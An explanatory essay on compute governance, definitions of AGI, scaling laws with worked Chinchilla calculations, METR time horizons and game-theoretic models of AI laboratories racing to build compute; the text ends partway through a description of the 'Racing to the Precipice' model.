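# Compute Governance, the Race to Scale Towards Artificial General Intelligence, and Data-Centred Policy

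## What the dispute is about

Compute governance is AI policy that works by controlling access to computing power or using knowledge about who has it. "Compute" means the computing power that trains or runs an AI system, and also the chips that supply it. The leading AI laboratories buy enormous numbers of chips because they expect more compute to yield more capable AI and, eventually, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Governments restrict chip exports, subsidise chip factories and attach legal duties to models that took a great deal of compute to train. Critics think this focus is misplaced, and want policy to focus instead on data, openness and the practical problems that AI could help to solve.

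### One training run

Writers on AI policy usually divide the inputs to an AI system into data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls these the "AI triad" and adds the people who put them together. A recent example of an AI system is Beam, a language model from the company Reflection. Beam has open weights, which means that anyone can download the numbers the model learned in training and run or alter them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection built it.

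The data began as 245 billion web pages, some from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and some from outside suppliers. Deleting exact copies left 97 billion. Reflection then filtered out near-duplicates and poor writing, which cut the English web text from 111 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to just under 10 trillion. Adding other languages, computer code and scanned documents brought the total to 13.7 trillion unique tokens. Reflection trained on 23.8 trillion by repeating much of the material, partly because the training run needed more tokens and partly because it thought the best text was worth repeating.

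Algorithms are the methods that turn data into a model. Beam has 501 billion learned parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token, so it takes little compute to train and run for its size. Reflection first tested each change of method or data on smaller models and estimated how much compute the old recipe would have needed to match the result. By that measure, models trained with a widely used open filter for web text would have needed 1.35 times as much compute to match those trained with Reflection's own filter. The inputs can therefore partly replace each other, and a better filter can reduce the number of chips needed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the past decade better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year.

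Compute comes in two units that are easy to mix up. FLOP counts arithmetic operations in total, such as multiplying 2.4 by 1.7. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them, so the two differ as miles differ from miles per hour. The literature does not help: Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, have to warn readers that "FLOPs" is a total while "FLOPS", with a capital S, is a speed. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to correct the model afterwards. For Beam that gives

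6 × (23.4 × 10⁹) × (23.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Reflection used 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so together they could have done about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, about eight times what the run actually used. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and this run also lost time recovering from 103 interruptions. An estimate of what a laboratory has trained, based on the number of chips it owns, is therefore likely to be far off.

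Chips do the arithmetic, and a data centre supplies the electricity, cooling and network that let thousands of them work as one machine. Inside one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, each chip exchanges data at 1.8 terabytes a second. Links between racks carry less than a tenth of that, so Reflection arranged the model to keep the heaviest traffic within a rack. Several power events also shut down the whole fleet. A cloud provider runs such sites and rents out the machines, so the developer doesn't have to build its own, and Reflection left its provider to fix most of the power faults. Public institutions can also run these sites. A Swiss supercomputing centre trained Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, using about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an estimated 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, according to *Apertus* (2025). Apertus took twice as many FLOP as Beam, despite having a seventh of the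 parameters, because it uses all of its parameters on every token.

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the first and broadest stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of mostly human-made data. Reflection then trained Beam for about four days on science, programming and long documents, a stage it calls midtraining. Other models had rewritten or generated much of this text. Then came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, automatic checks grade the result, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Beam made over 100 million attempts in about four weeks on about 10,500 chips. This stage used roughly twice as many chip-days (chips multiplied by days) as pretraining.

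For each of those chips that was adjusting the model, four or five were producing attempts, which is inference, or running a trained model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports the same pattern in Olmo 3, a family of open models, where generating answers took most of the time and energy of reinforcement learning. The pattern does not hold for the much smaller EngGPT2, for which pretraining took about 235,000 of roughly 250,000 chip-hours, according to *EngGPT2* (2026). A regulator who counted only pretraining would count nearly all of EngGPT2's compute but perhaps a third of Beam's.

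Using the finished model is also inference. A copy of Beam runs on eight chips, or four if compressed. Very few organisations could have trained Beam, but a great many can run it, and they do not need Reflection's permission because the weights are open. They can also let Beam reason for longer on each question, which uses more compute and improves its scores on programming tests.

### What laboratories mean by AGI

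Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, write that human-level AGI has gone from far-fetched speculation to a target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. It is less clear what would count as human-level AGI.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) plan for a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system that out-reasons nearly every lawyer and chemist but cannot wire a house or turn a patient in bed could meet DeepMind's standard and still fail OpenAI's, if enough of the work that people pay for is physical. OpenAI's standard can also change with the economy, because what counts as economically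 valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, as Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney points out in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

Other definitions use different standards. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult and scores them from 0 to 100% on tests designed for people. This standard requires less skill than the 99th percentile, but gaps in everyday abilities lower a system's score heavily. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as a standard, arguing that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way.

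For some years, a large contract depended on the definition of AGI, because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the two companies tried to define that point. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement tied it to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies gave a panel of independent experts the job of deciding whether AGI had arrived, and in April 2026 they agreed terms that appear to drop the clause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rewrote the company's principles that month with less emphasis on AGI, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

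In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked in a briefing whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes the briefing as proof that the term is now marketing, and Altman has also called it an "irrelevant marketing term". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that there would surely be trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra cannot. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, observes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

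Disagreement over what counts as AGI does not slow the buying of chips, since a laboratory can want a more capable model without settling what to call it. But it is a problem for lawmakers, because a rule that took effect "when AGI arrives" would invite argument over whether it had arrived. A rule based on an amount of compute would at least specify a number.

### Two outlooks on policy

Supporters of compute governance focus on chips because governments can control them more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, which are files and easy to copy. Chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, and a large cluster of them is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can use these properties to see who is developing powerful AI, steer computing power towards beneficial projects, and enforce rules against reckless ones. Possible measures include requiring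 reports on large training runs, subsidising chips for researchers and, at the extreme, requiring several parties to consent before a risky run goes ahead. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI, notes that governments could use control over chips to pause development or to speed it up, so supporting compute governance does not commit anyone to slowing AI down. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge dangers, including intrusion on privacy and the concentration of power, and would exempt small-scale computing.

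The other outlook starts from what AI systems do, and for whom. Gupta and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that a model becomes harmful only when it is exposed to particular data and used for a particular purpose. They compare two systems that pick out objects in images. The smaller, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a standard test, against 73.4 for one with 3 billion. This shows that a rule based on size can miss a capable specialised model, though a result on one narrow task does not show that small models rival large ones in general. Others who share this outlook favour openness. They do not want the few companies with the largest clusters to decide what AI is for, and they point to projects such as *Olmo 3* (2025), whose developers released the model and its training data, including 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text. Others doubt that general intelligence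 is a sensible goal and would put the money into tools for fields such as medicine or farming. These people share an emphasis more than a programme, so their position is harder to state and easier to caricature.

### Three policies under one name

"Data-centred policy" is itself a source of confusion, because people use it for at least three different aims.

Gupta and colleagues want to control risky data. If a modest model becomes dangerous after learning from a particular dataset, they argue, regulators should monitor that dataset. They define data broadly as anything a model processes during training or use, including a document that a user gives to a finished model. Reflection voluntarily applied this kind of control when it filtered harmful content and personal information out of Beam's pretraining text.

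People who worry about data scarcity want policy to supply useful data. A government or foundation would pay to collect, clean and publish material that would otherwise stay inaccessible or never exist. With Common Crawl and the Olmo 3 datasets, for example, Reflection could start from an archive it did not have to gather itself.

Authors, publishers and data workers tend to use "data-centred policy" to mean settling who may use data and who gets paid. These questions already affect what goes into a model. Reflection, for example, excluded code with restrictive licences and used licensed textbooks. The question of pay includes wages for data labelling, in which people mark up examples or grade a model's answers. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the data-labelling market was worth $5 billion in 2023, and much of the work goes to developing countries because pay is lower there.

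The aims of data-centred policy can conflict, as they do over the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. Someone worried about biological weapons wants the sequences restricted, while a vaccine researcher wants them published. The country that collected the samples may want a say in their use and a share of the profits. All three could support "data-centred AI policy" and still disagree about what the law should say. *Data-Centric Governance* (McGregor and Hostetler, 2023) uses nearly the same phrase for a different idea, the practice of turning rules for AI systems into datasets and automatic tests.

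### Holding both views

A person can favour both compute governance and data-centred policy. A government could, for example, require reports on the largest training runs and also pay for an open collection of medical images. Sastry and colleagues write that governing compute is "not the whole story" and that specialised military systems, which may need little compute, probably require other methods. Gupta and colleagues want the size and content of datasets to count alongside the features of the model.

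The two conflict when they compete for the same money or when one undoes the other's work. Open weights are the clearest example, because controlling clusters of thousands of chips does little about a model that anyone can download and run on four. There is also a factual disagreement about how much scale matters. Reflection found that Beam kept improving, with no sign of a plateau, as Reflection used more compute for reinforcement learning. People conclude from such results that whoever controls compute controls the frontier, but Gupta and colleagues call the size of a model a red herring.

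## Scaling laws and the belief that more compute yields more capable AI

The scaling hypothesis holds that an AI system's abilities grow with the compute used to build it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate a weak version from a strong one. In the weak version, a model's error rate falls along a predictable curve as compute grows. In the strong version, new abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls. They argue that an experiment could refute only the weak version, because the strong one doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when. A laboratory that spends a billion dollars on a training run is betting on something like the strong version, but the scaling laws it can use predict only the error rate.

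An older argument for scaling comes from the history of the field. In the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods able to exploit more computation had far outperformed methods with human knowledge built in. Chess programmers spent years encoding what strong players know, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on searching huge numbers of positions. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because building in knowledge does help at first, and researchers find it satisfying. Sutton thought learning and search were the two kinds of method that keep improving with compute. In today's systems, they correspond roughly to training and inference.

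This is a generalisation from a handful of cases, and it says nothing about how much improvement a given amount of compute will buy.

### Kaplan, Hoffmann and the formula

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models and found that error fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, which means that each tenfold increase cut the error by about the same fraction. They advised developers with ten times the compute to make a model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced that year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. The writer Gwern Branwen recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many researchers first scoffed at GPT-3 as a colossal waste. Opinion changed within about six months, once people had tried the model.

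Kaplan's advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text turned out to be wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. They tested this at full scale by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's existing model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text, and it did better on most tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces Kaplan's mistake to measurements taken early in training, before the models had finished improving, which made large models trained briefly look better than they were.

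Hoffmann's team summed up its results in a formula:

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, with compute ≈ 6ND.

"Error" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over tokens. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, since nobody can predict human writing perfectly. A/N^a is the error added by having a finite model, and B/D^b is the error added by having finite text. A and B set the size of these additions, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from fitting a curve to experiments. The second formula, six operations per parameter per token, is the rule that gave the estimate for Beam.

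### What a hundredfold increase buys

Hoffmann's team published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, so

error ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

The last two terms are the reducible error, the part that scaling can remove, and they come to 0.247. Ten times the parameters and ten times the text give

error ≈ 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

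The reducible error is now 0.124, almost exactly half of what it was. Compute has increased a hundredfold, from 5.9 × 10²³ to 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the formula multiplies N and D, and both grew tenfold. Repeating the step halves the reducible error again but requires another hundredfold increase in compute.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.247 |
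| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.124 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.062 |

This looks like a very small improvement for so much compute. An error of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. A hundred times the compute raises that to 16%, and the ceiling set by E is about 18%. Believers in scaling reply that average error hides the improvements that matter. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* argues that memorising facts lowers the error a lot, while reasoning correctly helps to predict only an occasional token. If so, a large gain in reasoning could lower the error only slightly. That is plausible, but the formula has no term for reasoning.

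The constants have also needed repair. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, rebuilt much of the data from the original paper's plots and found that the published constants fitted it badly. They also conflicted with the team's own advice. A budget is best spent when 1% more parameters would cut the error by as much as 1% more text, which happens when

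a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

For Chinchilla, the constants published with the model give about 0.028 on the left side and 0.046 on the right, which implies that it should have been smaller and trained on more text. The formula then puts the best size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 billion parameters and about 60 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. With Epoch's constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348, b = 0.366), both sides are about 0.028, which makes Chinchilla's proportions nearly ideal.

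Epoch's corrected constants change the worked example only slightly. The hundredfold increase removes 56% of the reducible error instead of 50%. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to another collection of web text, with the two exponents held equal at 0.353, and that fit also gives 56%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that when the exponents are equal, the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes as compute grows. That is why people quote "20 tokens per parameter" as a rule for models of any size.

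The bottom row of the table should be trusted less than the top one because the formula was fitted to models with up to about 16 billion parameters, and the bottom row describes a model with 7 trillion. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes Hoffmann's runs well when fitted to all of them. When it was fitted only to smaller runs, its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in compute widened.

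### How far the text will stretch

Each row of the table also needs ten times as much text as the row before, and people have written only so much. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to exhaust it some time between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, and training it would take

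6 × (15 × 10¹²) × (300 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

For comparison, Epoch estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Laboratories rarely publish such figures, and the largest training runs since then have probably used more. The text would be enough for runs using up to about fifty times as much compute as Grok 4's.

But few developers still train at 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that it doesn't account for the cost of using the model afterwards. A small model trained for far longer than the rule suggests is cheaper to run, which matters a great deal to a company with millions of users. Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens for each parameter it uses on a token, or 48 for each of its total parameters. At 1,000 tokens per active parameter, a laboratory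 would use up 300 trillion tokens at only 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about the size of Grok 4's run. So developers could already be at the data limit, or could reach it only with fifty times more compute, depending on the ratio of tokens to active parameters.

A laboratory that filtered web text for quality as strictly as Reflection did for Beam would have a stock much smaller than 300 trillion tokens. Repeating text has the opposite effect. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reports that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text, after which the benefit fades. Four passes would make 300 trillion tokens nearly as useful as 1,200 trillion, and because the ideal model size grows along with the amount of text, the compute ceiling would rise about sixteenfold. Developers also train on text written by other models. The stock of human writing therefore constrains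 pretraining, but nobody can use it to predict when scaling will end.

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Since late 2024, laboratories have put a growing share of their compute into work that needs no new human text. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the turning point. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and reported that its scores on competition mathematics rose with more of this training and with more compute used on each question. The model produces its own attempts, so the scarce input is problems whose answers can be graded reliably.

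Inference scaling means spending more compute on a question after training. The model can reason for longer or make many attempts. Suppose it has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try and a program can recognise a correct answer. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 63% for 100 tries and over 99% for 500. Without the program, someone has to find a correct answer among hundreds of wrong ones, and most of the advantage disappears.

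Repetition also doesn't help with a problem that the model cannot solve at all. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 several times on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A few more tries would help mainly with the mixed group.

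Both techniques therefore work best where a machine can check the answer. Consistent with this, Epoch AI found that a recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR has also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and the models keep changing, but the results suggest that more compute helps less where nobody can write a program to check the answer. The shift also creates a legal difficulty, because a rule that counts only training compute misses the compute a developer uses at inference.

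### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure AI capability in a more natural unit than next-token error, which means little to people outside the field. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The model usually finishes much faster than the person.

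GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Newsroom America reports that horizons on the original chart doubled every four months, or grew eightfold each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the work in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

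Forecasters who follow AI closely have struggled to keep up with its progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be around 24 hours. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called that forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. But the uncertainty range for that measurement was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and had often guessed how long they take humans.

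In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of improvement is therefore more certain than any one model's time horizon. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early progress in the trend was therefore easier than it looks, and the recent progress is more impressive.

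A harsher criticism is that the tasks are too clean. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI work inside the companies. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. This is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough, because the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from a separate index of AI capability, not a METR measurement. But a gap in this direction is to be expected, since METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and that scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Naam makes a good case against taking a horizon of 26.7 hours to mean that AI can do three days of someone's job.

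Time horizons are also weaker evidence about the effect of compute than people tend to assume, because METR plots them against model release dates. Over the same period, laboratories bought more chips, improved their methods and collected better training problems, and the chart cannot show how much each contributed.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

The clearest example of using inference compute to obtain a result came on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a flow can develop a singularity, a point where the solution blows up, in finite time.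 About 10,000 AI agents found the proof, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that they ran on a model OpenAI had not released. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The run lasted 88 hours and totalled 880,000 agent-hours, equivalent to a century of continuous work by a single agent. OpenAI estimated the compute cost in the millions of dollars, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), or roughly $1 to $10 per agent-hour.

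The contribution of the number of agents is harder to judge. OpenAI described the model as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model at the time, so the run combined better training with more inference. A hundred agents might or might not have eventually found the same proof. Human work may also have contributed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the problem and had put drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, and they suspect that their work influenced the result. According to ClawBeat, OpenAI did not explicitly rule out that usage data in general helps to improve its models. If a human idea did point the agents in the right direction, the run still shows that compute can do a lot with a good idea, but that is a different claim from saying that compute produced the proof without human help.

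This approach also suits mathematics unusually well, because Lean can reject a bad proof using very little compute. Ten thousand agents looking for a better school curriculum would have no comparable way to test their proposals.

### Hooker's case against scaling

Sara Hooker, who used to lead the research lab of the AI company Cohere, thinks the industry has drawn the wrong lesson from all this. Hooker asked whether bigger is always better in a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. *On the Slow Death of Scaling* gives a blunter answer, arguing that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters.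 Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, reports that Hooker found the same trend across two years of entries to a public leaderboard of open models.

Such comparisons use parameter counts, but training compute depends on parameters multiplied by tokens. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, was trained on only about 366 billion tokens, or two per parameter, using about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama-3 8B therefore used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM. BLOOM's developers, working before Hoffmann's result, followed the pattern of GPT-3 and trained a huge model on too little text. Its poor performance is stronger evidence about how they divided compute between parameters and tokens than about the value of compute.

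Falcon is a better example for Hooker's argument. It was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, close to the recommended 20 per parameter, and took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Llama-3 8B, yet it performed worse. The scaling formula cannot explain this. With Hoffmann's published constants, it predicts a reducible error of about 0.19 for Falcon and about 0.26 for Llama-3 8B, so Falcon should have performed clearly better. Something outside the formula must have improved in the seven months between the two releases, probably the quality of the text and the training after pretraining.

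Hooker's pairs of models differ in both method and compute, so they are not a fair test of whether compute matters less than it did. When developers run something like a fair test, keeping the method fixed and changing only the compute, more compute still helps. Meta trained versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on the same amount of text, and the larger one, which used nearly nine times the compute, scored well above the smaller. Hoffmann's much more careful comparison of 400 models found the same pattern, at least for prediction error. Hooker's comparisons mostly show that each unit of compute now yields more capability than it did. This trend is known as algorithmic efficiency, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year.

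As training methods improve, a given ability takes less compute to reach, so a model that only a very large company could train this year may be within reach of a university in a few years. But better methods also bring larger gains to developers with more chips. A laboratory that buys ten times the compute and improves its methods threefold has the equivalent of thirty times its old compute, and a rival with the same methods and a tenth of the chips stays ten times behind.

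Hooker's point about prediction is stronger. As Dubach summarises it, scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining error and are little help in predicting how a model will do on actual tasks. A buyer of chips can therefore expect a better model without knowing what it will be better at. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin make the same objection to the strong hypothesis. METR's charts and the Navier–Stokes proof don't refute it, since no scaling law predicted either.

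It is also unclear whether better methods alone could sustain progress if the supply of chips stopped growing. METR found that AI was roughly doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, takes this as evidence that extra research labour can achieve a good deal even without extra compute. But some improved methods may help only in very large training runs. If many of them are like that, Davidson writes, algorithmic progress could be much slower for a laboratory that cannot keep increasing its training compute.

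## Why laboratories race to amass computing power

Companies often compete without racing. Two bakeries on one street may both buy better ovens, but each stops when another oven would cost more than it would earn, and the second-best bakery can still make a living. In a race, much of the reward goes to whoever is ahead, so each firm's best speed depends on its rivals' speed, and all of them may go faster than they would if they could decide together. Several firms may also build at once because the market is expanding and each expects plenty of customers. This can look like a race from outside, but all of them end up better off.

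AI laboratories and their suppliers are all expanding at the same time. Whether they are racing matters for policy, because firms caught in a race might welcome a rule that slowed everyone down, but the same rule would hurt firms that benefit from growing together.

### Three payoff tables

Suppose firms A and B must each decide whether to build large new data centres or keep only the compute they already have. Each cell below gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

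In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm does better by building, whatever the other does:

| | B holds | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding. B faces the same payoffs, so both build and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held.

A stag hunt takes its name from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either could catch a hare alone:

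| | B holds | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A's best reply is to match the other firm, to hold if it holds and build if it builds. The outcomes where both hold and where both build are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Two laboratories would be in this position if building alone gave a laboratory a lead but also a risk of disaster that outweighed the lead.

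With joint growth, which game theorists call Deadlock, both firms build and are glad they did:

| | B holds | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. That is a reasonable guess, but both firms can end up building in all three games. A large order for chips is therefore no evidence of which game they are playing.

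Two facts would help distinguish a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and joint growth. One is whether a firm would still amass computing power if it knew that its rival would hold back. It would in a prisoner's dilemma or under joint growth, but not in a stag hunt. The other is whether the firm would accept an enforceable rule that made both firms hold back. It would in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, but not under joint growth.

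There is some evidence on the enforceable rule. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause if several well-funded laboratories close to the frontier, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* that September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for AI companies to slow down together. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, quickly agreed. If they meant it, they were not describing joint growth, but they could have been describing either of the other two games, because in both a firm wants its rivals to stop when it does. Amodei's first proposal was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check whether companies kept their word. Such checks are essential in a prisoner's dilemma, where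 each firm gains by cheating, but they would also reassure the players in a stag hunt.

Statements like these are easy to make. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and a leader may gain from any rule that keeps the laboratories in their current order. A laboratory's response to a rival's visible setback would be more informative. If the laboratory slows down, the stag hunt is the better description of the race.

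Whether racing benefits both sides also depends on the risk of disaster. In the experimental game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop unsafely earn 2 each per round, while two who always play safe earn 1 each. Over a whole race, the safe players can expect 59 each, and the unsafe players 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. The unsafe pair are therefore worse off than the safe pair once the risk exceeds 9/68, or about 13%, although each player is still tempted to be unsafe in every round.

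Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion for firms that can change speed at any time. Their two firms choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), while safety advances at a fixed speed g, somewhere in between. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. At low risk only racing is stable. At intermediate risk racing and restraint are both stable, as in a stag hunt, and at high risk only restraint is. Two firms level with each other and with safety earn at least as much by restraint as by racing if

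hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β).

The hazard is roughly the yearly chance of disaster if both firms race, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If racing together makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, the hazard has to reach 5% a year before the firms would be better off slowing down, even if both did so. The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so a 4% yearly chance of a catastrophe for everyone would not be enough to make slowing down worthwhile for them.

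### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model of an AI race is about safety rather than chips. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

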